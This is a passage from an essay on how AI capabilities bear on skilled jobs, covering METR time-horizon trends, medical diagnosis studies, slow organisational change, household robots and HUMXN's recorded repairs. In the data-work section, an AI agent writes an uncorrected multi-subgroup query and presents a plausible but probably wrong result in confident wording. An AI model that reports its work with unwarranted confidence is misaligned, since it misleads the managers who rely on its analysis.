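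Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest at the start of 2026 was about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year, reaching 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by late 2027.

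The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. METR has few very long tasks, and it has to estimate how long people would take on some of them. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

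Equal increases in human time also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also differ from most paid work in having a clear goal and usually a way to score the answer. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR has added tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models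 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmarks and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work grew at the pace on METR's chart, a 33-fold gap, or five doublings, would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's pace between June and October, so the delay is getting longer.

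The benchmark is more relevant to freelancers than to employees. A customer who hires a stranger online usually has to write down what she wants, which makes the job more like one of METR's tasks. An employee's week includes work that nobody has written down, such as finding out why the sales and finance teams report different revenue.

### A plausible chart from a 300-line query

The undated essay *A vision of AI for data work*, by a data scientist, describes a product manager at a software company who wants to see how many people use a feature each day on phones and on computers. She used to look for a dashboard or ask a data scientist. Now she can ask Claude Code, an AI agent. With access to the company's data, it can find the tables, write the query and draw the chart almost immediately, and it will answer as many follow-up questions as she has.

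The essay's real example is less encouraging. A manager wanted a breakdown that her company's system for analysing experiments didn't offer, so she asked Claude. It wrote a query several hundred lines long and tested each subgroup of customers separately for a statistically significant effect, without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold and 20 independent subgroups, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that doesn't exist. The data scientist skimmed the query and thought it was probably wrong, but the result looked plausible and the write-up was confidently worded.

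Software companies normally have a second programmer review new code before they use it. Data teams often have no such review before someone presents a chart at a meeting. The essay recommends that specialists build trusted tables with settled definitions, and that AI only translate a manager's question into a short query on them. That would make the answers much easier to check. It would also preserve some specialist work, though a company probably needs fewer people to maintain tables than to answer every question.

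Better models would write fewer bad queries, but some of what an analysis needs isn't in any table, such as how the shop's staff chose who got the discount. A good agent would ask about this, and the manager can answer without being a data scientist. This gap in the agent's knowledge therefore protects her job more than the data scientist's.

### Diagnosis without a doctor

Medicine provides a test of AI working without an expert. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians separately investigated simulated patients and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives the results.

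| Correct diagnoses | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials. Generalists would normally refer patients like those in the hard cases to a specialist, so the emergency cases make the fairer comparison. The AI still did far better than the physicians on the emergency cases.

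The main problem in the British trial of medical chatbots was that members of the public left out important symptoms. MAI-DxO addresses this by choosing its own questions. But its patients were simulated, and real patients may forget when the pain started or lie about drinking. In a hospital, someone also has to examine the patient, carry out the tests and take responsibility for the decision. The study therefore shows that AI can do much of a physician's reasoning, a large part of the job, without a physician.

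Adding an expert doesn't always help. Autor describes an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which AI's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. Giving the radiologists those predictions didn't improve their diagnoses. They often overruled the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones, even when their own judgment was better.

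Autor concludes that radiologists need training in how to use AI. A hospital could also let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to radiologists, which would avoid the mistake, save money and leave radiologists with fewer scans to read. The experiment doesn't show which approach is better for patients. Comparisons with drills and nail guns leave out the possibility, shown in the experiment, that an expert with a good tool can do worse than the tool alone.

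### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They think people should treat such delays as problems to solve, and they criticise those who want to preserve existing professions for their own sake.

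They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In the first results from one of their projects, AI agents wrote research papers on their own, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Developers can train a model on programming problems by running its code and rewarding it when the code works. That is harder to do with a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

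Lifland and colleagues would presumably answer that a model that speeds up AI research will help close the gap. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic partly supports that answer, but METR also reported the failures on judgment tasks that same month. Programming can speed up research a great deal while people still choose what to research.

The two parts of Kapoor and colleagues' argument apply to different kinds of skilled work. A data scientist whose job is mostly open-ended is protected because AI can't yet do that work well. One whose job is mostly verifiable, such as cleaning tables and fixing broken reports, is protected only while her employer is slow to reorganise. Reorganising can take a long time in a bank with old computer systems and a cautious legal department, but change comes much faster on a freelance platform, where customers have no departments to reorganise. Job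 posts there for writing and coding fell relative to other posts within months of ChatGPT's release.

AI can also spread through new companies when existing ones are slow to adopt it. A start-up that sells sales forecasts made by AI agents doesn't have to persuade an existing data team to change. It can take the team's customers, or eventually those of the team's employer. Factories that were slow to buy computerised lathes faced similar competition from factories that bought them sooner.

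### Why houses are hard for robots

Electrical work on a fuse box is safer from AI than building a software dashboard. Schaal explains this with roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox: many things people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. One explanation is that evolution has had far longer to improve how animals see, balance and grip than how people do algebra. Nearly everyone can pick up a loose screw, while mathematical ability varies widely. Machines also have less data to learn physical work from, because the internet contains a great deal of code but few records of what it feels like to tighten a terminal.

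Computerised machine tools are an early example. They spread to wood and plastic decades after metal, partly because heat affects those materials differently and they contain more irregularities. A nineteenth-century wall is far less predictable than a block of steel in a factory, since it may contain brittle wire, abandoned gas pipes and the work of several previous owners.

If ten features of an electrical job, such as the type of panel and the condition of the wires, can each take four forms, there are more than a million combinations, and no company can program a robot for each one. In a factory, $5,000 of programming for a part adds only 50 cents to the cost of each copy if the robot makes 10,000. The same $5,000 spent on one house would be more than the $3,000 an electrician charged for the panel in the earlier example. A robot becomes practical in houses only if it can handle an unfamiliar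 one with almost no preparation, so general abilities matter much more there than strength or precision.

Companies have begun to offer robots for simpler household work. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid robot that can vacuum floors, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish (Broderick, 2026, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*). A robotics company in San Francisco is betting that humanoids can work in the cluttered, unpredictable homes that earlier machines handled poorly (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*).

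De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a San Francisco woman who tried Tau's robot in the summer and thought it did a solid job. A person was controlling it remotely, so the visit is evidence that the robot's body can do some housework, but not that AI can control it alone. Mistakes are also easier to fix in cleaning than in wiring, because a robot that misses a crumb can go back for it.

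Remotely controlled robots could affect trades before autonomous ones do. Manual workers have had some protection from distant competitors because their work has to be done in person. If a remotely controlled robot could do delicate work on site, its operator could live wherever wages were lowest. Plumbers would then compete with workers in other countries, as freelance web designers already do, unless licensing rules kept those operators out.

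### Free plumbing in return for a recording

In October 2026 the data company HUMXN (2026) offered qualifying homeowners in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami free plumbing, electrical work, heating and air-conditioning repairs, or cleaning of carpets and air ducts. In return, the technician wears equipment that records the job. HUMXN pays the home-service company and turns the recordings into training data for companies that develop AI and robots.

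Besides the finished repair, the company wants to record what a technician looks at first, what she tests, how she chooses a tool, how she handles the unexpected and how she decides that the job is done. It chose different cities because an air-conditioning technician in Miami sees different equipment and faults from one in Minneapolis, and old buildings in Chicago have their own plumbing problems. The plan is a sensible response to the variety of houses and the shortage of data. HUMXN thinks such recordings can be far more useful to robot developers than a manual or an instructional video.

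The method resembles General Electric's record-playback more than numerical control, since it starts with what a skilled worker does. But a playback machine repeated one machinist's movements for one part, and the factory needed the machinist again for the next part. A model that learns from thousands of plumbers might handle a sink none of them had seen, without anyone needing to call them back. HUMXN's founder wants the people who create the value to share in it. The announcement mentions free repairs for homeowners and payment for service companies, but no extra pay for the technicians who wear the equipment.

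The recordings may also be less useful than HUMXN hopes. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes wearable sensors that record video. Video shows a plumber's hand on a wrench but not how hard she is pulling, and she knows when to stop by feeling the joint tighten. A robot might learn the right force through practice, but it would break some pipes in the process. HUMXN's offer shows that companies expect to sell data on skilled manual work, but it is little evidence of when a robot will be able to do that work.

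AI diagnosis may become useful before robots can do the physical work. If the recordings teach AI how an experienced electrician traces a fault, a less experienced worker could make the repair by following its instructions through a headset. The electrician would then have to compete with people who lack her judgment.

In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to "get a job in plumbing", presumably because robots would take longer to do it. But in Autor's account of earlier automation, computers took over clerical and factory work, and the people who would have done it competed instead for jobs computers couldn't do, such as cleaning offices and serving food. That held down wages that were already low. The same could happen in plumbing, although newcomers would arrive more slowly because the trade takes years to learn and usually requires a licence. The United States has more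 than three times as many software developers as plumbers and pipefitters, so if one developer in twenty became a plumber, the number of plumbers and pipefitters would rise by about a sixth.
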